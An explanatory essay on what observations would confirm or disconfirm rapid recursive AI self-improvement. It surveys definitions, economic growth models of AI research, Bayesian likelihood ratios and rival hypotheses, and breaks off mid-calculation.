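# What observations could confirm or disconfirm rapid recursive AI self-improvement

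## What rapid recursive self-improvement means and what makes a claim testable

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which better AI systems speed up the development of still better ones. The intelligence-explosion hypothesis is that this feedback will become strong enough to make capabilities grow at an ever faster rate. For most of the hypothesis's history, there was little evidence to test it against, because no AI system could do much AI research. Leading AI companies now use their own best models to help build the next ones, so people could check some of its consequences within months or a few years. The difficulty is working out which observations would support the hypothesis, which would count against it, and which would occur whether or not it is true.

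### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, he reasoned, a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" would design better machines than people can. Those machines would also be better designers, so each generation would improve on the last. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

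The last step of Good's argument needs a premise he left out. Suppose a machine is 10% better than its predecessor and designs a successor that is 5% better again, which designs one that is 2.5% better, and so on. Each machine is a better designer than the last, as Good imagined, but the line never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the missing premise, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He called it the "proportionality thesis." Whether it holds is an empirical question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or a scarce input holds up the loop.

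How long the growth lasts also matters. A quantity growing exponentially doubles at regular intervals. Most models of an intelligence explosion assume faster-than-exponential growth, in which those intervals shrink. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that many quantities grow this way for a while and then slow down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. So a burst of fast growth is weaker evidence than it looks, at least for the version of the hypothesis in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

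### Three meanings of one term

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things, so much of the public argument goes wrong before anyone considers the evidence. METR, an independent nonprofit that measures AI systems' capabilities and risks, described this confusion in a 2026 research note. (Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR nevertheless has close ties to the industry it monitors.) Everyone agrees that the term refers to feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but they disagree about how strong the feedback has to be.

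Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into its own development. METR puts the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk in this group, and the software developer Willison (2026) similarly defines the term as "when AI systems help train their successors". Recursive self-improvement in this sense is already happening. The definition is also very broad, since almost every technology in human history has contributed to its own improvement, as Cunningham and colleagues remark.

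Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Nathan Lambert sets three conditions in *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects. The loop must be closed, so that models keep producing better models. Each model must yield a bigger improvement than the last. And the loop must keep running without losing efficiency to friction. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but he thinks friction will break all three conditions, so he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

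The remaining usage defines recursive self-improvement by who does the work. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), use the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and write that AI has not reached this point. Journalists often mean the same thing. Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026), for example, defines it as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes Clark elsewhere calling this the "maximalist" version and distinguishing it from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the gains compound.

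Full automation of AI research and accelerating growth can each occur without the other. A laboratory with no humans could slow down as its problems got harder. Growth could also accelerate while people remained involved, so *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) counts human researchers as part of the system whose feedback needs measuring. A company's announcement that it had automated its research would settle whether humans were still involved, but not whether growth was accelerating.

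Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their technical work and instead ask whether there is "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up AI progress even when every outside input, such as researchers and chips, stays fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Nobody could observe that, so the more useful sense is a period in which AI-driven AI research makes capabilities grow at an ever faster rate. An acceleration is a rise in the growth rate of a measure. If a new technique raises performance once and growth then continues at its previous rate, only the level has changed.

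"Rapid" also needs a measurable threshold. Economists have proposed thresholds for the whole economy, such as William Nordhaus's growth of 20% a year, but economic output could lag well behind events inside AI companies. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill describe a software intelligence explosion as several years of AI progress compressed into one, driven by better algorithms and data on a roughly fixed stock of hardware. This is closer to something people could check soon.

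An experiment from March 2026 shows that whether a result confirms recursive self-improvement can depend on the definition used. Karpathy set an AI coding agent to improve the training of a small language model and left it running for two days. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, and that the same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. An AI system improved the way people train AI systems, which confirms recursive self-improvement if the term covers all feedback, though even this is generous because the agent was tuning a much smaller model than itself. The result doesn't show whether growth would be faster than exponential. Testing that would require knowing whether a better-trained model makes a better research agent, and whether the agent's next round of work yields more or less than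 11%. The first round would look the same whether later gains grew or dwindled. The criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) is useful here because it requires gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next.

The same number can support one of the two meanings and count against the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, chips and spending, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. They spread that gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% more research productivity per point. In their model, self-sustaining acceleration would need about 15%. The survey is therefore evidence that AI helps research a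 good deal, but not enough over that period to make the acceleration self-sustaining. They think the fourfold figure is too high, which would widen the gap, but also that the return per point has been rising, which would close it.

### What AI research consists of

Help with one part of AI research may not speed up the whole, because each improvement goes through several steps. Someone has an idea, perhaps that a change to a model's architecture or mix of training text will make it learn faster, and someone writes the code. Researchers then train small models with and without the change, interpret the results and test the promising changes at larger scale. The changes that still help go into a large training run, which produces the new model. Developers also prepare data throughout this process, filtering huge bodies of text for the first phase of training and building tasks with gradable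 answers for later phases.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, divides the work of AI research and development between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments from crashing, find efficiency gains and assemble datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with engineering. It had also begun to help with data. An employee of a leading company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built himself. By mid-2026, Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained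 in choosing which goals to pursue.

The parts depend on one another. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes twice as fast, and further improvements in coding won't make it any faster. Anthropic met a version of this problem when human review became the new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

AI research uses computing power, or compute, for experiments, for the large final training run, and for running any AI systems that do the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, with experiments taking most of the rest. An AI system that produces ten times as many ideas still has to test them on the same machines.

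Growth in compute also makes the evidence harder to interpret. The world's stock of AI chips increases about 3.3-fold a year, by another estimate in the same paper, and the leading companies have been hiring fast. More money, chips and staff could therefore raise capabilities steeply with little help from AI. And a feedback loop that has just become self-amplifying may start too slowly for anyone to tell it from ordinary progress. Burtsev concludes that rapid capability growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying feedback. In his model, the test is whether the feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of research, and the slope of a benchmark chart can't show that by itself.

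### Risky predictions and likelihood ratios

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a successful prediction counts in a theory's favor only if it could easily have failed. A risky prediction, in this sense, is likely if the hypothesis is true and unlikely if its rivals are true, so its failure would count against the hypothesis. "AI will write more code next year than this year" is a poor test of the intelligence-explosion hypothesis because people who reject the hypothesis expect the same thing.

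The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis against its rival before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion starting within two years, and 80% to a rival view on which AI is a good research tool that leaves the growth rate of capabilities about where it was. The odds are 1 to 4. They then learn that AI writes most of the code at a leading company, which had a probability of, say, 95% on the explosion view and 90% on the tool view. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.06, so the 20% becomes 21%. Suppose instead that the growth rate of capabilities rises for two years running, although compute and staff grow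 no faster than before, and that this had a probability of 60% on the explosion view and 10% on the tool view. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 4 and the 20% becomes 60%. This second prediction was risky for the explosion view, because if the two years pass without such a rise, the ratio is 40% divided by 90% and the 20% falls to 10%.

These probabilities are invented, and people will disagree about the values for real evidence. A likelihood ratio compares the hypothesis with a particular rival, so its size depends on the rival. Widespread AI-written code, for example, is strong evidence against the view that AI would never be useful in research, but hardly any evidence against the view that AI is a useful tool. Ratios can be multiplied only when the observations are independent, so ten benchmarks that rise together because of one new training method count as closer to one piece of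 evidence than to ten.

This would have suited Good. As a Bayesian statistician, he treated probability as a degree of belief to revise as evidence comes in. Gizmodo reports that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that new data could change his mind.

People with settled views on AI progress sometimes explain away evidence against them. Toner and colleagues found two camps at their workshop, believers who expected rapid progress towards extremely capable systems and sceptics who expected a plateau. Each camp had assumptions that could explain why contrary evidence would prove temporary. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, the sceptics could blame a lack of general intelligence, and the believers could blame poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. When AI automated more research tasks, the believers could expect those tasks to speed up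 the automation of the rest, and the sceptics could answer that the easy tasks had gone first. Each reply is plausible, but with enough such replies a view can be defended against any evidence, so it matters what each side committed to before the results came in.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging such manoeuvres by looking at a whole research programme over time. Scientists rarely abandon a theory over one failed prediction, and he thought they were often right not to. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they revise instead. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's laws, which were the hard core, and revised the belt by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted spot. A programme is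 progressive when its revisions predict new facts that are then confirmed, as this one did, and degenerating when they only explain away failures. Astronomers also tried to explain Mercury's odd orbit with an unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Lakatos set no deadline for such judgements, and he allowed that a degenerating programme can recover.

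## Growth models and the conditions under which progress accelerates itself

Good's argument left open whether each improvement would help research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one. Economists who study AI have turned this question into an equation adapted from Charles Jones's 1995 model of technological progress. The equation gives an exact condition for progress to accelerate itself, and people can try to measure most of the quantities in it.

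### The basic equation

Let A be the level of AI software. Most economists use algorithmic efficiency for this, so when A doubles, developers need half as much computation to reach the same performance. Let R be research input, which for now means the number of human researchers. In the model, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually put λ below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 40%.

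The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects the next step. If φ is 1, a fixed team improves software by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks as software gets better, because the team has already found the easier ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Cunningham and colleagues note that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research.

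Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = R^λ / A^(1−φ)

The quantity 1−φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research input R stays fixed and φ is below 1, the growth rate of software efficiency A falls as A rises. The growth rate stays steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^(1−φ), which happens when A grows λ/(1−φ) times as fast as R. This ratio is the returns to research, r. If r is 2, software efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of cumulative research input.

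Researchers can therefore estimate r before AI does any research on its own. If efficiency and the research effort behind it have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems can do all the work of AI research, and that the stock of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

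dA/dt = A^φ × A^λ = A^(φ+λ)

growth rate = A^(λ−(1−φ))

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than 1−φ, or equivalently if r is greater than 1, which is the condition for a software intelligence explosion. If r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially. If r is below 1, research gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows, and the growth rate falls toward zero.

Progress can accelerate even as research gets harder, provided each doubling of AI researchers' efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this condition with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If each doubling takes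 three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, then four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the two researchers write the next three in a month and a half, each later doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress in the model becomes infinite eight months from the start.

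In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out a weak step in this reasoning. R does grow in proportion to A if A measures inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to run a model of a given ability. But existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to train one. More efficient training lets a developer build a more capable model on the same chips, and nobody knows how many extra researchers the added capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the gain is proportional, which they call "potentially questionable." The assumption could also be too cautious, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

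### Why one fast period is not enough

Even after progress has sped up, it may be hard to tell whether r is above 1. In the simple case where 1−φ = 1, r equals λ, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That is about 13% less time at r = 1.2 and about 23% more at r = 0.7.

Suppose software was doubling in efficiency every six months when AI took over the research, and the sudden increase in research labour cut the next doubling to 30 days. (Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two.) The doublings would then go like this:

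| Doubling after automation | Days needed if r = 1.2 | Days needed if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 26 | 37 |
| Third | 23 | 45 |
| Fourth | 20 | 56 |
| Fifth | 17 | 69 |
| Sixth | 15 | 85 |

A year of extraordinary progress can occur even if the feedback loop is slowing down. The first doubling is six times faster than before automation whether r is 1.2 or 0.7. At r = 0.7, each later doubling takes longer than the one before, but software still doubles six times in under 11 months. For nearly two years, each doubling takes less than the six months it took before automation.

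The useful evidence comes from comparing successive doubling times, but small differences between them will be hard to detect. One estimate that Eth and Davidson cite put the past doubling time for the training efficiency of language models somewhere between 5 and 14 months. With that much uncertainty, nobody could tell whether a second doubling took 13% less time than the first or 23% more.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how quickly that happens also depends on 1−φ. If λ is 1, an r of 0.7 means that each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, the figure in Forethought's report. An r of 1.2 with 1−φ = 1 requires λ to be 1.2, which is above its usual ceiling, although some estimates from AI research are that high. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and 1−φ = 1.01. With those values, each doubling takes 76%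 as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half, provided that r does not fall and nothing else slows progress.

### When research also needs compute

Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, and conclude that full automation could well set off an explosion on fixed hardware. They assume that AI can do every research task and that r stays above 1 for long enough to matter. r can't stay above 1 forever, because research can't improve software that has reached its physical limits. But they see no reason why those limits should lie just above the level of the first systems that can replace human researchers.

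Eth and Davidson also assume that past software progress is a guide to r. This is the weakest part of their argument, because that progress happened while hardware was growing fast. Researchers may have found better algorithms mainly because they had more chips to test them on. They may also have been finding the easiest ideas at each new scale of computing, and a fixed stock of chips would offer no new scales. For these reasons, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2.

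Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, deal with the problem by making compute a separate input. In their model, research input R depends on both research compute K and research labour L:

R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. An example makes the formula less forbidding. Give compute and labour equal weight, start them both at 1, and let AI multiply the labour while compute stays where it is. Research input then grows as follows:

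| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. This leaves only the compute term, and R can never exceed γ^(σ/(σ−1)) × K. Near that ceiling, research input is practically fixed, so the growth rate falls unless φ is above 1, just as it did with a fixed team of people. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

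When σ is above 1, extra labour can raise R without limit, and the condition for an explosion is again φ + λ > 1, or equivalently r > 1. When σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1−γ)λ > 1, which is harder to meet because λ is multiplied by labour's share of the work, 1−γ.

A value of σ slightly below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but not acceleration that people could observe in the next few years. A thousandfold increase in labour not quite doubles research input at σ = 0.5, but raises it about 17-fold at σ = 0.9. A 17-fold rise might be enough to fit several years of progress into one, although progress would still slow down eventually.

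A deeper disagreement is whether the compute available for experiments really stays fixed. Eth and Davidson point out that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If someone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. If reducing the compute needed per experiment were as good as adding chips, K would in effect grow along with A, so both inputs would rise together and σ would no longer matter.

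Whitfill and Wu's second version of their model has no such way past the ceiling. It replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its best models. Better algorithms get more out of a given amount of compute in both experiments and the final training run, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Progress then depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. A fixed ability to extrapolate from them wouldn't remove the ceiling, but an ability that kept improving could raise it. OpenAI has already extrapolated across a large gap in compute, predicting some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much.

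Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate is well above 1 when they count raw compute and about zero when they count near-frontier experiments, so the answer depends on which version is right. It would help to observe how small an experiment a company trusts, as a fraction of its largest training run, and whether that fraction falls once AI designs the experiments.

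### How long each round takes

Delays, as well as limited compute, could hold up the loop. In the basic equation, better software speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to find an improvement and build it into a new model before that model can help find the next one, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord works out how this delay affects the mathematics.

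If every round of improvement takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capabilities can't become infinite by that date. They can still grow faster than exponentially if each round adds a larger percentage than the last. Capabilities can become infinite by some date only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough that their total time is finite. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit and capabilities never become infinite.

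Eth and Davidson had considered the delay and suggested that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, for example, a developer could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model larger. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum beyond which it can't be shortened. His argument counts against growth to infinity, which nobody in the debate expects, but still allows capabilities to grow at an ever faster rate.

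Ord's model depends on what he calls the generation time, which is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes. Outsiders could estimate it from the gaps between the models that a company uses in its own research. The doubling time can fall even when the generation time does not, because each new model can bring a bigger improvement. If the gaps between models stopped shrinking, any further acceleration would have to come from bigger improvements.

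### Adding up the feedback

The basic model assumes full automation, which AI companies haven't reached. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a condition that people could check while humans still do part of the work. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms feeds back on itself through two loops. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, as φ describes. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths together. Progress accelerates itself if the total is above 1.

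Rearranging this gives three factors whose product has to be greater than 1:

- the returns to research, r
- the response of research effort to more capable models
- the response of capabilities to better algorithms

In the basic model, doubling efficiency under full automation doubles the number of researchers, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and only r is left. Today, the product of those two factors could be much less than 1.

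This is the source of the threshold of 15% more research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On past data, doubling the effective compute behind a model raises its score by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect, and they take r to be about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles research productivity, or raises it by about 15% per point, compounded.

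The threshold depends on r. If r were 2, the threshold would drop to about 8%, below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues derived from Anthropic's staff survey. Their conclusion that progress isn't yet accelerating itself therefore depends as much on r as on the survey. How research effort responds is even less certain, and METR considers the link from capabilities to algorithmic progress the hardest to determine. One way to estimate it is to use the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that share.

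The factors can also change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of model training than others, which could produce what they call growth spurts. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the compute in a training run, training can become at most twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on chips already uses 50% of their capacity, perfecting it can only double its speed. During a spurt, every test of self-sustaining acceleration could come out positive even though the acceleration would later end. Knowing which kinds of algorithms AI is improving would help, because quick gains in code that is easy to check may not carry over to the design of new architectures.

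Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could accelerate its own development for some time with little effect on economic output. Flat productivity statistics would therefore be weak evidence against an explosion. Better models also bring in revenue that buys more chips and data, so AI progress partly causes the growth in compute that makes capability trends hard to interpret.

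### Tasks that only people can do

In all the models so far, enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Better AI helps by raising capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work each unit of compute produces on those tasks. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency, since Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task.

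If AI became infinitely efficient at the tasks it could do, people would all move to the remaining tasks, which would then limit research. Tadepalli shows that research output can't exceed (1/h)^(1/(1−τ)) times what the human researchers would produce alone, where h is the share of tasks that only people can do and τ measures how easily one task can make up for another. If τ is 0, every task is indispensable, and output can at most double when people still have to do half the tasks. If τ is 0.5, the limit is fourfold when people do half the tasks and a hundredfold when they do a tenth. Progress can keep accelerating only if h shrinks fast enough for this limit to rise faster than research gets harder.

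Greater capability alone can't make progress accelerate itself either. If AI learned to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, developers would have to spread the same compute over more kinds of work. They would have no more AI researchers than before, and total research could never exceed the combined labour of the people and the AI systems.

Tadepalli's condition for an explosion therefore has two parts, and both must hold:

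- Efficiency more than doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.
- The limit set by human-only tasks also more than doubles for each such doubling.

The lower of these two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run, so a very high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other. People always keep some tasks in this model, but an explosion can still happen if the share of tasks they keep shrinks fast enough.

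Efficiency gains can be measured by how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed benchmark score falls. Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all AI research tasks and who can do them. Tadepalli estimates it from time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI systems can complete, and data on how long different tasks take people. In the main estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Only the part of the time-horizon trend that comes from better software counts, because growing compute also lengthens time horizons.

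This calculation depends on the strong assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, although some short research decisions may be harder than long stretches of coding. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the model can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's objection. Given these limits, the calibration suggests that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, with returns close to 1. If that is right, time horizons could keep lengthening quickly while progress fizzles, because the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls too slowly.

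## Rival hypotheses and the observations that would separate them

Evidence can favour an intelligence explosion only over a particular rival hypothesis, so the rivals have to be clear first. Four hypotheses cover most of what informed people expect. People who hold different ones can agree that AI already helps with AI research, but they disagree about what happens next.

### Four hypotheses

Under the hypothesis of a sustained software intelligence explosion, AI takes over more and more of AI research, and each software gain brings the next one sooner, even with a roughly fixed stock of chips. In Toner and colleagues' version, AI at first makes research perhaps 20% more productive than people working alone, and the boost later grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Some tasks resist automation at first, but faster progress soon produces systems that can do them. A sustained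 explosion can still end. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), describe an intermediate case in which software improvements alone bring more than three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates.

An acceleration that fizzles would begin the same way. AI might even do all the research, as in one scenario from Toner and colleagues' workshop, but the research would yield too little to keep progress compounding, and capabilities would level off. Progress could also fizzle because people still had to do some essential task, or because the loop ran short of data or chips. METR's economists don't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

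A third possibility is that progress keeps tracking compute and data. Better algorithms would still matter, but mainly as a way to make use of more chips and more data, so a flood of AI researchers would change little. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this idea:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capabilities, A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 10 and A is 5, C is 50. Doubling A to 10 doubles C to 100, but raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 100 until the company gets more chips. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, makes a similar case for data, arguing that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Algorithms do seem to have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, which fits the equation. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have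 looked for algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for and find other kinds of algorithms.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will set the pace at which AI transforms society. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they want to know how trials could become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compare AI to electricity and the internet.

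This hypothesis is largely about effects, so it can be true alongside any of the other three, even during an intelligence explosion. Some people at Toner and colleagues' workshop thought that systems good enough to automate AI research would still need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, to do well in other fields. Others found it self-evident that such systems would succeed at many other tasks too.

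Kapoor and his co-authors also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and most tests of recursive self-improvement use the checkable kind. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the test with better models, so their view about capabilities could soon turn out wrong, but they could still be right about institutions.

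### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives the result that each hypothesis makes likely. "Open" means that the hypothesis fits either result.

| Observable | Sustained explosion | Fizzle | Compute and data | Organisational pace | When people could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of capabilities | Rises repeatedly, with no matching rise in the growth of inputs | Rises once or twice, then falls | Rises only if compute or data grow faster | Open | First rises within two years; whether they continue, only afterwards |
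| Efficiency gains on fixed compute | Each doubling comes sooner than the last | A burst, then slower doublings | Gains soon run out | Open | Within two years |
| Returns to research (r) once AI does the work | Stay above 1 for many doublings | Start below 1 or soon fall below it | Below 1 without more chips and data | Open | Rough estimates within two years; lasting value only afterwards |
| Share of research tasks AI completes unaided | Rises to nearly all | May also rise to nearly all | May rise, with little effect on the pace | Rises for checkable tasks, lags for open-ended ones | Within two years |
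| Effect of restricting experiment compute | Progress slows a little | Slows a little at first, a lot later | Slows a lot | Open | Early effect within two years; late effect only afterwards |
| Jumps between model generations | Grow, or come closer together | Grow, then shrink | Follow the growth of compute and data | Open | Within two years |
| Effects outside AI companies | Open | Open | Open | Lag well behind capabilities | Mostly afterwards |

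The share of research that AI does can't distinguish an intelligence explosion from a fizzle, despite the public attention it gets, because progress could either accelerate rapidly or peter out even if AI did all the research. The returns to that research are more informative. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a 2026 post listing events that would change its author's mind, treats these returns as the key variable.

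Jumps between generations are easier for outsiders to see. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), propose that AI research sustains itself if each generation, without human input, improves the next by more than the previous generation managed. This test needs to account for the time between generations. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, each gaining 9 points on some index, then switches to releasing one every two months, each gaining 4. The jumps are less than half as big, but the rate of improvement has risen from 1.5 points a month to 2.

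The source of the jumps matters too. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where testing an idea takes few resources. They expect less in pretraining, the long first phase of training, because testing whether a change works at scale takes many more. A run of gains from better prompting would be consistent with a fizzle, but growing gains from pretraining would be harder to reconcile with one.

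Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), blame the disagreement among experts on a lack of strong evidence. An obvious test is to cut the compute available for experiments, since Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from past data depending on how they measured compute. But Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that there is a good chance scarce compute won't slow an explosion until its late stages. If so, a company that ran the test next year might find that AI labour made up for the lost compute, and still be limited by compute later.

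This difficulty affects most of the table. Two years of good data could do a lot to separate either kind of acceleration from progress that tracks compute and data. Separating an explosion from a fizzle takes longer because the two differ mainly in how they end. Toner and colleagues note that when nobody has yet hit a bottleneck, it is hard to know whether none exists or whether one hasn't started to slow progress.

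### If the capability slope doubles once

Something like what the first row of the table describes may already have happened. Salvaggio reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier rate. If the estimate is right, how far should it move someone's beliefs, leaving aside for now what caused the change?

Kapoor and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't predict how fast capabilities will improve, so the calculation needs only the other three. Suppose someone assigns prior probabilities of 20% to a sustained explosion, 40% to a fizzle and 40% to progress that tracks compute and data. They then estimate how likely one doubling of the slope was under each hypothesis. An explosion and a fizzle both start with an acceleration, so 70% and 60%, respectively, seem reasonable.

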